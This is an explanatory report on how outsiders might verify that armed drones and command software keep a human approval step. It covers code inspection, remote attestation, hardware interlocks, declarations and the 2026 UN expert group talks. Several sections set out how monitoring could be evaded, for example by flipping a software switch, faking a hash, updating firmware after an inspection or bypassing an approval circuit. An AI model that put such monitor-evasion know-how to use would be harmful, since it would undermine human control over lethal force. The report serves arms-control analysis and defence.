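# Verifying that weapons software and command systems keep a human decision point

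## What a human decision point is and why outsiders cannot see it

A typical armed drone carries a camera, a radio link and a weapon. A person at a control station watches the video and decides what the drone attacks. With different software, the same drone could pick out a target and attack it without waiting for anyone. The airframe, camera and bomb would be the same, so someone who photographed the drone from a satellite or walked around it in a hangar could not tell which software it had. The physicist Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, counts around 40 countries that own armed drones.

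Governments say a person will decide on each use of lethal force and on any nuclear launch. To check that promise, outsiders would need evidence about a step inside software and military procedure, whereas arms control has mostly dealt with objects that inspectors can count.

### The terms

A human decision point is a step that a weapon or command system cannot pass until a person decides to attack. A person at such a step is "in the loop", while a person "on the loop" supervises a system that attacks unless someone stops it. If the person does nothing, the attack goes ahead only when that person is on the loop.

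Some defensive weapons already work with a person on the loop, because a missile can arrive faster than anyone can approve the shot. The Phalanx, an American gun that protects ships, has an automatic mode for this reason. The US Department of Defense's 2012 rules let supervised weapons defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but barred them from selecting people as targets.

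An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense's policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses nearly the same definition. The text reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, so a weapon can be autonomous even when a human supervises it. A remotely operated weapon is uncrewed and attacks only on an operator's command. The Pentagon's closest category, "semi-autonomous", is broader because it includes missiles that home in on a target by themselves after an operator has chosen it.

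An engagement is one attack on one target or defined group of targets. The Pentagon gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a group that an operator may select as a whole. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The Pentagon's directive does not settle whether the original approval covers hunting them down one by one. Anyone matching human decisions to attacks needs to know, because a state that may define its group as "any armoured vehicle in this valley" can claim one human decision for a week of autonomous attacks.

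Verification means checking a party's compliance using evidence that does not depend on that party's own statements. Transparency is a state's own account of its weapons and rules. A defence ministry that publishes its targeting procedures is being transparent and may well be telling the truth, but publishing them does not verify its compliance.

### Where the decision point sits

A human decision point can be in software. A modern armed drone may detect objects with its sensors, classify them, track them, rank them as targets and show the result to an operator, then wait for a command. In the code, the decision point is a condition that allows weapon release only if a valid command for this target has arrived. If a programmer deletes the condition, or sets it to count as met, the weapon becomes autonomous and every earlier step runs as before. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures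 for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wrote that for weapons with these abilities the conversion "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, likewise notes that lethal autonomy may be just a setting. Converting an older drone that cannot recognise targets would take much more work.

Some of these conditions rarely apply. Under the 2012 American rules, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses its radio link, it must not select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen. In software, that rule is a branch that runs only when the link fails, so a visitor would not see it run in any demonstration where the radio works.

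The relevant code may also be somewhere other than the drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the lethal decision is moving into command software, which merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, already does much of the merging and coordinating. CSIS is arguing for a new American definition, and its claim that such software will soon select and attack targets without an operator is a forecast. Still, a drone that fires only on command would pass any test of the drone itself, even if a program gave the command.

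The decision point can also depend on doctrine, meaning the orders, staffing and time limits under which people use the weapon. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, as having an operator on the loop. Yet in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final call on each target. If so, the military runs a potentially autonomous weapon with a person in the loop, partly through design and partly through operating procedure. Outsiders have little evidence of this beyond the manufacturer's statements. Where procedure alone keeps the operator in place, a new order can remove the operator without any change to the code.

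Understaffing can weaken a decision point in a way that is harder to notice. According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small drone involves three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides to attack. If an army instead gave one person 20 drones, each finding a target every minute, the software would still wait for approval every time, but the person would have only three seconds for each target. Gubrud and Altmann raised a related doubt about the American rules, which depend on an operator "selecting" the target. They asked whether the operator must move a cursor over the target's image or can just say "Go".

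### Why there is nothing to count

Satellites can photograph a missile silo, which is a large concrete shaft. Enriching uranium for a bomb takes cascades, long rows of linked centrifuges, and Kallenborn cites these as the kind of big, obvious indicator that autonomy lacks. Conventional arms control also dealt with visible objects. Under the now-defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and a related agreement, the Vienna Document, states exchanged photographs of their weapon types and, for tanks, the calibre of the main gun and the unladen weight. Inspectors could then compare a tank with its declaration.

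Inspectors could check a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles fairly easily, because bomb bays, guns and hard points (the fittings under a wing or fuselage that hold weapons) are visible from outside. Altmann would also prefer such a ban on security grounds, but thinks it is too late because too many countries own armed drones and will not give them up. If a rule instead permits remotely operated weapons and forbids autonomous ones, inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a drone is legal, since both kinds can look the same. Reading the code would not be enough either, because the owner could load a different version after the inspection.

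Doctrine is no easier to observe. Kallenborn points out that an army that fields autonomous weapons has to fit them into its training, organisation and staffing. This produces manuals, rosters and standing orders, but most of these are kept indoors, and foreigners see only what the state chooses to release.

Gubrud and Altmann expected powerful autonomous weapons to need development and testing so extensive that a state would struggle to hide it. That seems fair for swarms meant to destroy major weapon systems, but it is a poor guide to small weapons. Hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home, and Kallenborn thinks a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills.

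An alleged drone attack in Libya shows how long uncertainty about a human decision can last. A 2021 United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, had hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers there, and some analysts concluded that it had done so autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency also denied that anyone had used the drone in that way, while acknowledging that Turkish systems were capable of it. The drone's appearance is not in dispute, but it cannot show whether a person made the decision to attack.

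### What states have promised, and who wants proof

The promises for conventional weapons are loose. The US Department of Defense requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Britain speaks of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO of "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to a comparison in The Cove, an Australian Army website. United Nations talks on a common text will run through 2027 and 2028, and its legal form is undecided, Anews, a Turkish outlet, reported in November 2026. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty have all affirmed human control over nuclear launch, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. But the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) finds no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on enforcement.

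Rivals want proof because speed matters in combat. Altmann argues that autonomous weapons attract militaries because they could react in a fraction of a second, while a remotely operated weapon is slowed by seconds of communication delay and perhaps minutes of human thought. The delay hardly matters against a weak opponent, but against an equal it can mean losing the target or the weapon itself. A state that keeps its promise to preserve a human decision point while its rival secretly breaks the same promise may lose engagements it would otherwise have won. This gives even governments that intend to comply a motive to keep a hidden autonomous option. Reliable evidence of compliance would weaken that motive on both sides.

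States often obey weapons bans without any verification. Gubrud and Altmann give the examples of expanding bullets, fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and blinding lasers. But no state expects to lose a war because it lacks blinding lasers. Autonomous attack could be far more useful to an army, and a state that wanted to cheat could prepare it inside legal equipment. Altmann also warns that opponents of past treaties sometimes used an alleged lack of verifiability as a pretext. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended research into technical ways of verifying it.

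A state's own public may worry instead about whether the armed forces follow their own rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a rare inside look by the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress. The auditors surveyed 10 officials on 10 AI projects, out of more than 300 at the Pentagon. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is tiny, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the tenets cover much more than the decision to attack. The tenets are also guidance from a memo, which has less force than a department instruction. Even so, citizens cannot safely assume that someone will monitor a system if officials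 on the project do not know.

Vague wording makes it even harder for the public to check whether a human decision point exists. The United States said in 2016 that it had deliberately left "appropriate" human judgment flexible because the right level varies with the circumstances. A Senate panel has since approved draft rules that would make the phrase more specific by requiring human supervision, a means of stopping the system and records of how it selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Investigators could at least request those records later.

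### Hashes and digital signatures

Records are only useful if their owner cannot quietly rewrite them. Two standard tools of cryptography help with that.

A hash is a short code computed from a record, which changes if any part of the record is altered. For example, a record might say that operator 7 approved an attack at 14:02 on target 31, which gives the digits 7, 1, 4, 0, 2, 3, 1. A toy hash could multiply the first digit by 1, the second by 2 and so on, then add the results to get 7 + 2 + 12 + 0 + 10 + 18 + 7 = 56. If someone later changes target 31 to target 32, the sum becomes 63 and no longer matches.

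The toy is easy to cheat, because changing the operator from 7 to 0 as well brings the sum back to 56. Real hash functions are designed to prevent this. SHA-256, which is widely used, turns a record of any length, even hours of video, into a 64-character code. Nobody has found two different records with the same code, and nobody can run the calculation backwards to recover the record. An outsider could still identify a very short record by computing the hash of every likely version and seeing which one matches.

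Gubrud and Altmann call the hash a "digital seal". In their scheme, a state keeps the full record of an attack and gives only the hash to an implementing organization. This international body would hold hashes, inspect equipment and open inquiries under a treaty. If a dispute arises months later, the state hands over the record and the organization recomputes the hash. A match shows that the record has not changed since the state deposited the hash, but not that the record was true or that the state recorded every attack.

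A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check with a linked public key. In a toy version, operator 7 publishes the numbers 87 and 3 and keeps the number 19 secret. To sign the hash 56, the operator's device multiplies 19 copies of 56 together and divides by 87. The remainder, 32, is the signature. Anyone can check it with the public numbers by calculating 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 and dividing by 87, which leaves a remainder of 56, the hash of the original record. The altered record has the hash 63, so the same signature fails.

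A valid signature proves that someone used the operator's secret key, but not that the operator was the one who used it. The toy key is also easy to break, because anyone who factors 87 into 3 × 29 can work out the secret number. Real keys of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows a practical way to factor with today's computers.

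## Inspecting weapons before they are used

Suppose a treaty permits remotely operated weapons and forbids autonomous ones, and an inspector visits an air base to examine an armed drone. The inspector could read the drone's software, have an onboard chip generate a signed report of the software loaded on the drone, or open the airframe to inspect the wiring and processors. Each method would give evidence about the drone on the day of the visit, but the other treaty members mostly care about what it will do later in a war, when no inspector is present.

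### Reading the source code

Source code is the text that programmers write. A program called a compiler then translates it into the instructions that a processor runs. Reduced to one line, the firing software of a legal drone might be:

```
if target_matches and operator_approves: fire
```

An illegal version leaves out the operator:

```
if target_matches: fire
```

A drone that needs the operator's approval to fire and one that doesn't will behave differently only when a target matches and the operator has not approved the shot. An inspector therefore cannot tell them apart by watching a demonstration in which the operator approves every shot. The inspector would have to show the drone a valid target, have the operator do nothing, and see whether the drone fires. A cheat could still pass this test by adding a line of code that drops the need for approval after a certain date. A test before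 that date would not reveal the line, but someone reading the code could find it.

The inspector would need to read far more than the line of code that fires the weapon, though. In the legal version, "operator_approves" is a label for a value in the drone's memory, and other software sets that value. If only the code that receives the operator's command can set it, a person is in the loop. If the target-recognition program can set it as well, the drone can attack autonomously, even though its firing line is identical to the legal one.

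Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposes limiting the inspection to who can send the command to fire. He divides a weapon into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret and are assumed to contain AI. On a drone, the weapon-release subsystem would be a verification zone, while fuel management could stay in quarantine. The inspector traces every input to the release subsystem. If a command to fire can come from a quarantine zone, the drone fails the inspection, because an AI could be sending it. A short program between the zones, which Mittelsteadt calls a checkpoint, could let some messages through and block others. For example, it could let a secret navigation program send target coordinates to the weapon but block any command to fire. The tracing has to continue at the control station, where software could be sending the command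 with nobody touching the controls.

Armies will probably not show inspectors even this much. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that an inspection can expose a weapon's vulnerabilities to a rival, and Altmann expects armed forces to reject software inspection as far too intrusive. Zones would reduce the exposure, because states could keep their most secret technology out of any zone they had agreed to open. But Mittelsteadt concedes that more transparency brings more cyber risk. A rival who has read the code that controls firing knows which code to attack. He also concedes that many current weapons are too interconnected to divide into zones. His scheme therefore suits weapons that engineers have yet to design, and it may slow even those down by sending every command through one checkpoint.

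An inspector who reads the source code also cannot be sure that the army has installed the code it shows. The inspector could compile the source code, compute the hash of the result and compare it with the hash of the program in the drone. (Both sides would need the same compiler and settings, because different compilers produce different instructions from the same source code.) But if the drone's own software computes the installed program's hash, an illegal program could store the legal program's hash and return that. The inspector could instead plug in a device that copies the memory directly, but the copy would include everything else in that memory, which may be what the army wanted to protect. An article in War on the Rocks describes the same difficulty for AI agreements in general, where each extra measure of assurance may expose valuable information and efforts to limit the exposure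 leave doubt.

Even a perfect inspection goes out of date when the army loads new software. Scharre and Lamberth note that a state could update its weapons quickly and in large numbers after inspectors leave, far more easily than it could build extra missiles. They call inspections a weak solution unless states can overcome this problem. Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors keep the hash of the code they approved and compare it at the next visit, or fit the drone with a device, so far theoretical, that regularly computes and broadcasts the hash. But legal updates, such as bug fixes and responses to new kinds of jamming, change the hash just as illegal ones do, so inspectors would have to examine every update or accept unexplained changes.

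Mittelsteadt also suggests a way to monitor a drone between visits without access to its code. Running electronics emit faint electromagnetic radiation, known as Van Eck radiation, and a sensor on the drone could learn the normal pattern and report any departure from it. He cites research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a nearly identical method detected malware more than 99 percent of the time. A combat drone would probably be harder to monitor, because ageing circuits, power lines, radar jammers and legitimate software updates can all change what the sensor picks up.

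### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is a way around the false hash. A trusted chip, separate from the drone's main processor or walled off inside it, holds a secret key and produces a signed report stating which software the drone has loaded. The process begins when someone switches the drone on:

1. A small program that nobody can change after manufacture computes the hash of the next program due to start and sends it to the trusted chip. Engineers call this "measuring" the program.
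2. That program starts, measures the one after it, and so on until the firing software has loaded.
3. The chip combines each new hash with the previous ones into a single running value, which no program can overwrite.
4. The inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the running value together with that number, and the inspector checks the signature and compares the running value with the one for approved software.

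Suppose the drone loads three programs with the hashes 21, 56 and 34. A toy chip could multiply its running value by 10, add the new hash and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. The value starts at 0 and goes to 21, then to 72 (the remainder of 266), then to 75 (the remainder of 754). If someone has replaced the firing software with a version whose hash is 35, the value ends at 76 and the inspector sees the difference. The illegal software cannot prevent this, because the chip receives the software's hash before the software starts running. A cheat could easily bring the toy chip's value back to 75 by loading one more program, but a real hash function would prevent that. The random number prevents the army from saving a good report and sending it again later.

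Attestation gives the inspector evidence that the drone has loaded the approved code, without the inspector having to copy its memory. After the visit, the implementing organization could ask for a new report every month, and any new firing software would show up in the next one.

But a running value of 75 identifies the software without showing how it behaves. If nobody has examined the programs behind that value, the inspector learns only that the drone is running the same unknown software as last month. Someone still has to read or test the code once, and armies will object to that. The chip must also measure everything that affects the decision to fire. If the need for approval is a setting in a separate file, and the chip measures only the programs, the army can turn off that setting and make the drone illegal while the running value stays at 75. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the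 software may also be able to change it in memory after the chip has measured it. And the chip's report covers only the processor it measures, so a second computer elsewhere in the drone could fire the weapon.

The inspector also has to trust whoever built the chip. A manufacturer that keeps a copy of the secret key can sign a false report, and a hidden design flaw could have the same effect. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine how rival states could come to trust such hardware. They mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards. They also propose that two rival blocs each build a chip to the same specification, and that a device containing both lock itself if their outputs ever differ. This seems better suited to a data centre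 than to a weapon, because few commanders would accept a drone that might shut down in combat over a mismatch with a chip their rival had built.

Aarne and Petrie also want international staff to watch the factories and test a random sample of the finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a cheat slips *n* bad chips into production and inspectors test a fraction *p* of all chips, the chance that they test at least one bad chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testing one chip in 1,000 gives a 63 percent chance if there are 1,000 bad chips, but less than 10 percent if there are 100, which is enough for a useful force of drones. To raise the chance above 99 percent for 100 bad chips, inspectors would have to test one chip in 20. These figures assume that inspectors recognise a bad chip when they test one.

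### Circuits, radio links and processors

Engineers could also make the operator's command a physical requirement. In one possible design, the current that releases the weapon has to pass through two switches. The targeting computer closes one, and a separate circuit closes the other only after receiving a command with the operator's digital signature. The targeting computer has no wire to the second switch and does not hold the operator's secret key, so no software on that computer can fire the weapon alone. In Mittelsteadt's simpler version, no wire connects the weapon to the subsystem that contains the AI, so the AI cannot control the weapon.

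An inspector could check such a circuit without reading the targeting code, by following the wires and confirming that no current flows while the second switch is open. The separate circuit should be simple and fixed, because a programmable chip would bring back the problems of code inspection. Passing this inspection would prove that the weapon needs a signed command, but not that the command comes from a person, because the army owns the key and could give a copy to a program at the control station or in the drone itself.

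A technician could defeat the circuit with a short piece of wire across the second switch. That may be quick on one drone, but an army with 5,000 drones would have to open all of them. The people involved might talk, and an inspector might later find the broken seals. If the safeguard were in software, the army could disable it across the whole fleet with one update. Scharre and Lamberth mention building functions into hardware as a possible answer to rapid updates, and this difference in effort is the best argument for it.

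A command link is the easiest feature to check. The inspector can find the antenna and receiver and watch the operator steer the drone. But a link proves only that a person could command an attack. An autonomous weapon may carry the same radio so that its owner can recall it, and its software can ignore the radio without any change to the hardware. The absence of a link would reveal more, because a weapon that cannot receive commands after launch cannot wait for approval in flight. But it might still be a missile homing in on a target that an operator chose before launch.

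Inspectors could also look for processors able to recognise targets. Specialised AI chips do the many parallel multiplications in image recognition much faster than an ordinary processor. Mittelsteadt argues that if the weapon-release subsystem neither contains such a chip nor connects to one, AI probably does not control it. Inspectors would only have to look inside, if they had an agreed way to tell AI chips from other chips. He recommends this as a first check. It works better for large drones and ground vehicles, which must process a lot of data quickly, than for small drones, where an ordinary processor may be enough.

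Capable processors are also useful in legal drones. A remotely operated drone may use one to navigate under jamming or to outline possible targets for its operator, so a rule against such chips would outlaw many drones that fire only on command. An army could also remove the recognition hardware before an inspection and plug it back in afterwards. Or it could keep that hardware off the drone entirely and send the video to a computer on the ground that chooses the targets.

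### The claim that arms control is unverifiable

These obstacles help explain why the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up, judged such arms control unverifiable with current technology. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, NSCAI asks the US defence and energy departments to develop tools that would give other countries confidence that an autonomous weapon works as intended, without revealing sensitive operational details.

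The commission also opposed a global ban because it expected well-designed autonomous weapons to bring military and even humanitarian benefits, and because it saw little evidence that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures. Altmann wants a ban but agrees with the commission that inspectors can hardly ever confirm in advance that a drone could not attack autonomously, so supporters of a ban have less reason to attribute that verdict to the commission's other objections. He draws a different conclusion from it because he thinks inspectors can check secure records after an attack.

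The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and argue that AI systems have no comparable test. Research into the internal workings of neural networks might eventually provide one, but its methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

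Lamberth and Scharre (2023) are more hopeful than the commission. They accept that verification is challenging for any software-based military capability, but think several methods could achieve it if states are clear about what they have banned. In their 2022 paper, they consider inspections and also limits on features that are easy to see and hard to change. States worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could ban all small armed drones, autonomous or not. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, because a limit on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify. The obvious drawback of the drone ban is that armies would also have to give up small armed drones that are remotely operated.

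Scharre and Lamberth also suggest rules about visible behaviour, such as how uncrewed ships act near other vessels, and controls on the supply of advanced chips. They acknowledge that a software update could quickly change the behaviour. Chip controls would work only while a few countries made the chips that an autonomous weapon needs, and they would not cover small drones that can run on ordinary processors.

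Another objection to the sceptics comes from Gubrud and Altmann, who argue that a state would struggle to hide large-scale development and testing. A large programme employs many people who might expose it. Gubrud and Altmann would make soldiers and citizens responsible for reporting violations. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists whistleblower protections among four ways to check on AI developers.

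This argument is much weaker for a drone that already finds and tracks targets with a person in the loop than for a swarm whose drones have to practise together on a test range. The single drone's owner can test recognition, tracking and aiming openly because they are legal. The only step to hide is removing the human approval, which engineers could try out in a simulator. Gubrud and Altmann themselves saw a significant risk that states would secretly prepare autonomous options for weapons they had declared to be under human control.

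How good these checks need to be depends partly on how much warning a state needs. Mittelsteadt borrows a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who wanted verification to detect a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. Evidence of a swarm programme that takes five years to complete could meet that standard, but an inspection that finds legal software in March does not if the army can update its fleet with illegal software in April. Mittelsteadt adds that imperfect checks can still deter a state from cheating if it is unsure whether it would get caught.

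### What transfers from AI agreements

Much of the recent work on trusted hardware concerns data centres, because researchers want states to be able to check limits on developing powerful AI systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that run only approved functions, with protection against reinstalling older software. It also describes chips that work only when a verifier has signed each job, which it estimates are two to five years away. A similar chip in a drone could block any firing software that lacked the implementing organization's signature, including an illegal version loaded after the inspection. But the organization could also veto urgent repairs in wartime, and it is hard to imagine a major military agreeing to that.

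Other proposals work because data centres stay in one place. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven use on-site inspectors, only four use verification on the chips themselves, and the regime the paper adopts gathers chips into monitored facilities. But an army at war has to scatter its drones and hide their positions. A drone in the field may also be unable to answer a request for attestation because it has no power or is keeping radio silence. Inspectors could collect reports while the drones were in depots, but would lose contact with them when the army had the strongest motive to cheat.

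Even for data centres, the strongest checks are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites a four-level scale for AI audits, whose top level combines short-notice inspections, hardware attestation, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who devised the scale do not think the top level is feasible yet. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is cautiously optimistic about AI verification, but does not expect industry's tools to protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control.

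For drones, Aarne and Petrie imagine a "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip that could either report on the chip's activity or block forbidden actions. If it only reported, an army could stop the reports and break its promise at any moment, although the arrangement might last if both sides wanted assurance and could retaliate. Blocking forbidden actions would give a stronger guarantee. But they call the idea quite speculative, and they do not know how to turn an arms control promise into a rule that a chip can check.

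Cost could be another problem. Aarne and Petrie think a rise in security costs from 5 to 10 percent would be acceptable given the price of an expensive AI chip, but a cheap drone may not have such a chip.

Factory oversight, random testing of chips and attestation in depots are the methods most likely to carry over, but none of them would stop an army from swapping the guarantee processor for an unrestricted one when a war begins. Aarne and Petrie list this problem as an open question. Foreign inspectors would need to confirm, without learning too much about the rest of the weapon, that the processor was difficult to replace. Otherwise an army could pass every check in peacetime while keeping replacement processors in storage.

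## Transparency declarations and reporting duties

An army that will not let foreigners read its drones' software may still agree to describe in writing who decides on each attack. Such a transparency declaration is not proof, but it helps verification if its claims are specific enough for other evidence to contradict. Almost anything an observer might see would be consistent with the statement "Our forces exercise appropriate human judgment." If the army instead declares that "one operator approves each attack by this drone and controls at most two drones at once," an observer at an exercise could count the operators and drones and find that the limit is being exceeded.

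### What a declaration could contain

A declaration would have to begin with a list of weapon types, and states would need to agree on which weapons belong on it. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts made some progress on this in September 2026. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the group's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to a UN transcript made by speech recognition. On that reading, a drone with an autonomous mode belongs on the list even if its owner has only ever used it with a person in the loop.

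In den Bosch also narrowed the loophole that would let one human approval cover a week of attacks. An operator may approve a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, but only if the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out that group themselves. If they name a class of targets and the system chooses which ones to attack, the system counts as autonomous. A state that approved attacks on "any armoured vehicle in this valley" would therefore have to declare an autonomous weapon.

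For each weapon, the declaration could then give its modes of operation, who approves an attack in each mode, when lawyers reviewed it and how many people operate it. Some of these entries could be numbers. A December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have had states limit the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements for a weapon operating autonomously. Negotiators later took out the number of engagements. At the group's last session, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked to restore it, with support from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The limit on engagements would be the most useful of the four for verification, because outsiders can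 sometimes count attacks.

A recipient could compare each entry with evidence that the declaring state does not fully control:

| Entry | Evidence to compare it with | How a false entry could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon types | Sales brochures, export records, photographs | The owner lists an autonomous drone as remotely operated |
| Modes of operation | Manuals, other buyers' declarations of the same drone | The undeclared mode stays off while visitors are present |
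| Approval rules | Exercises, training courses | Commanders hold a separate secret order for wartime |
| Legal reviews | The date when troops first received the weapon | The review covered an earlier version of the software |
| Staffing | Control stations, recruitment, training schools | The army brings in extra operators for the exercise |

The simplest way to check a declaration about human approval is to compare the number of attacks with the number of operators. Suppose an army declares that an operator spends at least two minutes on each approval, and foreign observers attend an exercise with 12 operators. In one hour the operators have 720 minutes in total, enough for 360 approvals. If the observers count 240 simulated attacks in that hour, the declaration is plausible. If they count 1,200, the operators had an average of 36 seconds for each, so either they broke the two-minute rule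 or software approved some of the attacks. However, an army that expects observers can run a small exercise with plenty of operators and then operate differently in combat.

Procurement records are harder to fake, because manufacturers use them to determine what to build. The UN's disarmament office published a notice for a briefing on procurement by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (UNODA, 2026). It describes procurement as the stage at which states specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and check that the system works as required. If a state declares that its drone waits for an operator's command, but its tender calls for a drone that can find and attack moving vehicles after losing its radio link, other governments have good reason to question the declaration.

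UN inspectors used this kind of comparison in Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq denied producing biological weapons, but suppliers' records showed that in 1988 it had imported about 39 tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of it, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. But the Security Council had given the inspectors powers that no state would grant over its drones. Drone software also requires no bulk supplies that inspectors could trace, so the nearest equivalents are contracts, test-range bookings and training courses.

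### Why counting worked for tanks

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited NATO and the Warsaw Pact to 20,000 tanks each and capped armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Each member told the others how many of these weapons it kept at each site, and inspectors could arrive at short notice to count them. If the declaration listed 31 tanks at a barracks and the inspectors found 34, they had caught a false entry without learning anything secret about the tanks. The owner could not easily hide the extra three, because a tank weighs 40 tonnes or more and needs crews, workshops and transporters.

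Inspectors could count 31 drones at an air base just as easily and confirm the declared number, but all 31 could be running undeclared software. The numbers would also go out of date much faster. Ukraine alone built more than a million small drones in 2024, many of them for a single flight, so most of the drones in a January count might be gone by spring. Under the treaty, having more than 20,000 tanks was itself a violation, whereas a rule on human decision points would permit the drones and forbid a way of using them.

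The Vienna Document, a set of political commitments among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, is a more useful model because much of it concerns what armies do. Under the 2011 version, a state must notify the others at least 42 days before an exercise with 9,000 or more troops, and invite observers if it involves 13,000 or more. States also demonstrate new types of major weapons to one another. A government worried by unusual military activity nearby can ask for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours.

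A version for autonomous weapons could require notice of any exercise that uses an autonomous mode, with observers at the control station as well as on the range. It could also let a government ask within days who had approved a particular attack. The thresholds would have to be quite different, since 50 people might launch a large swarm. Observers at a control station would also learn more about an army's methods than observers who watch tanks cross a field, including how quickly its operators work and what its sensors can detect.

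### What the UN group accepted

The expert group officially adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026, though delegates did not finish until early on 5 September, after the chair had proposed to "stop the clock". The report contains elements for a possible future agreement and is not binding. After three years of work, the group dropped some of the wording that would have helped outsiders most in the last week.

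Traceability is roughly the ability to reconstruct afterwards how a weapon came to attack a particular target. The December 2025 draft did not mention it. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that paragraph 39(c) of the July 2026 draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A United Nations transcript shows that Mexico welcomed these words because they supported accountability. On 3 September, in den Bosch told delegates that some of them did not regard terms in this paragraph as agreed legal terms. He tried to keep the paragraph by adding clarifications.

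That failed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed all four concepts and references to design and development, and that Russia and the United States were among the states insisting on changes. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch later presented the result and described a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. An army could meet that requirement through testing before a war, whereas traceability would have given investigators a basis for asking about an attack after it happened.

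The report kept legal reviews, in which a government's lawyers decide whether it could lawfully use a new weapon, but left them to each state. Just before adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that each state would conduct the reviews "in accordance with its own obligations", and that nothing in the report required anyone to share source code or training data. No delegation took the floor to dispute this interpretation, but it does not bind other states.

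The December draft only encouraged states to exchange practice voluntarily, "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial secrets. Some exchange already happens on those terms. The Australian government has convened three expert meetings on legal reviews, in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025, and *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third. Governments are probably willing to attend because lawyers can compare methods without disclosing what they concluded about any particular weapon.

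Investigations also remained a national responsibility. The December draft required "effective internal mechanisms for the investigation, reporting and appropriate action" after incidents that might have broken the laws of war. A transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that in den Bosch said on 3 September he had cut paragraph 46 to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". The order of the earlier drafts suggests that this was the paragraph on investigations. The December draft gave no outside body a role in checking compliance, and in den Bosch's summary of the adopted elements mentions no such role. The summary lists a definition, prohibitions, human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and accountability.

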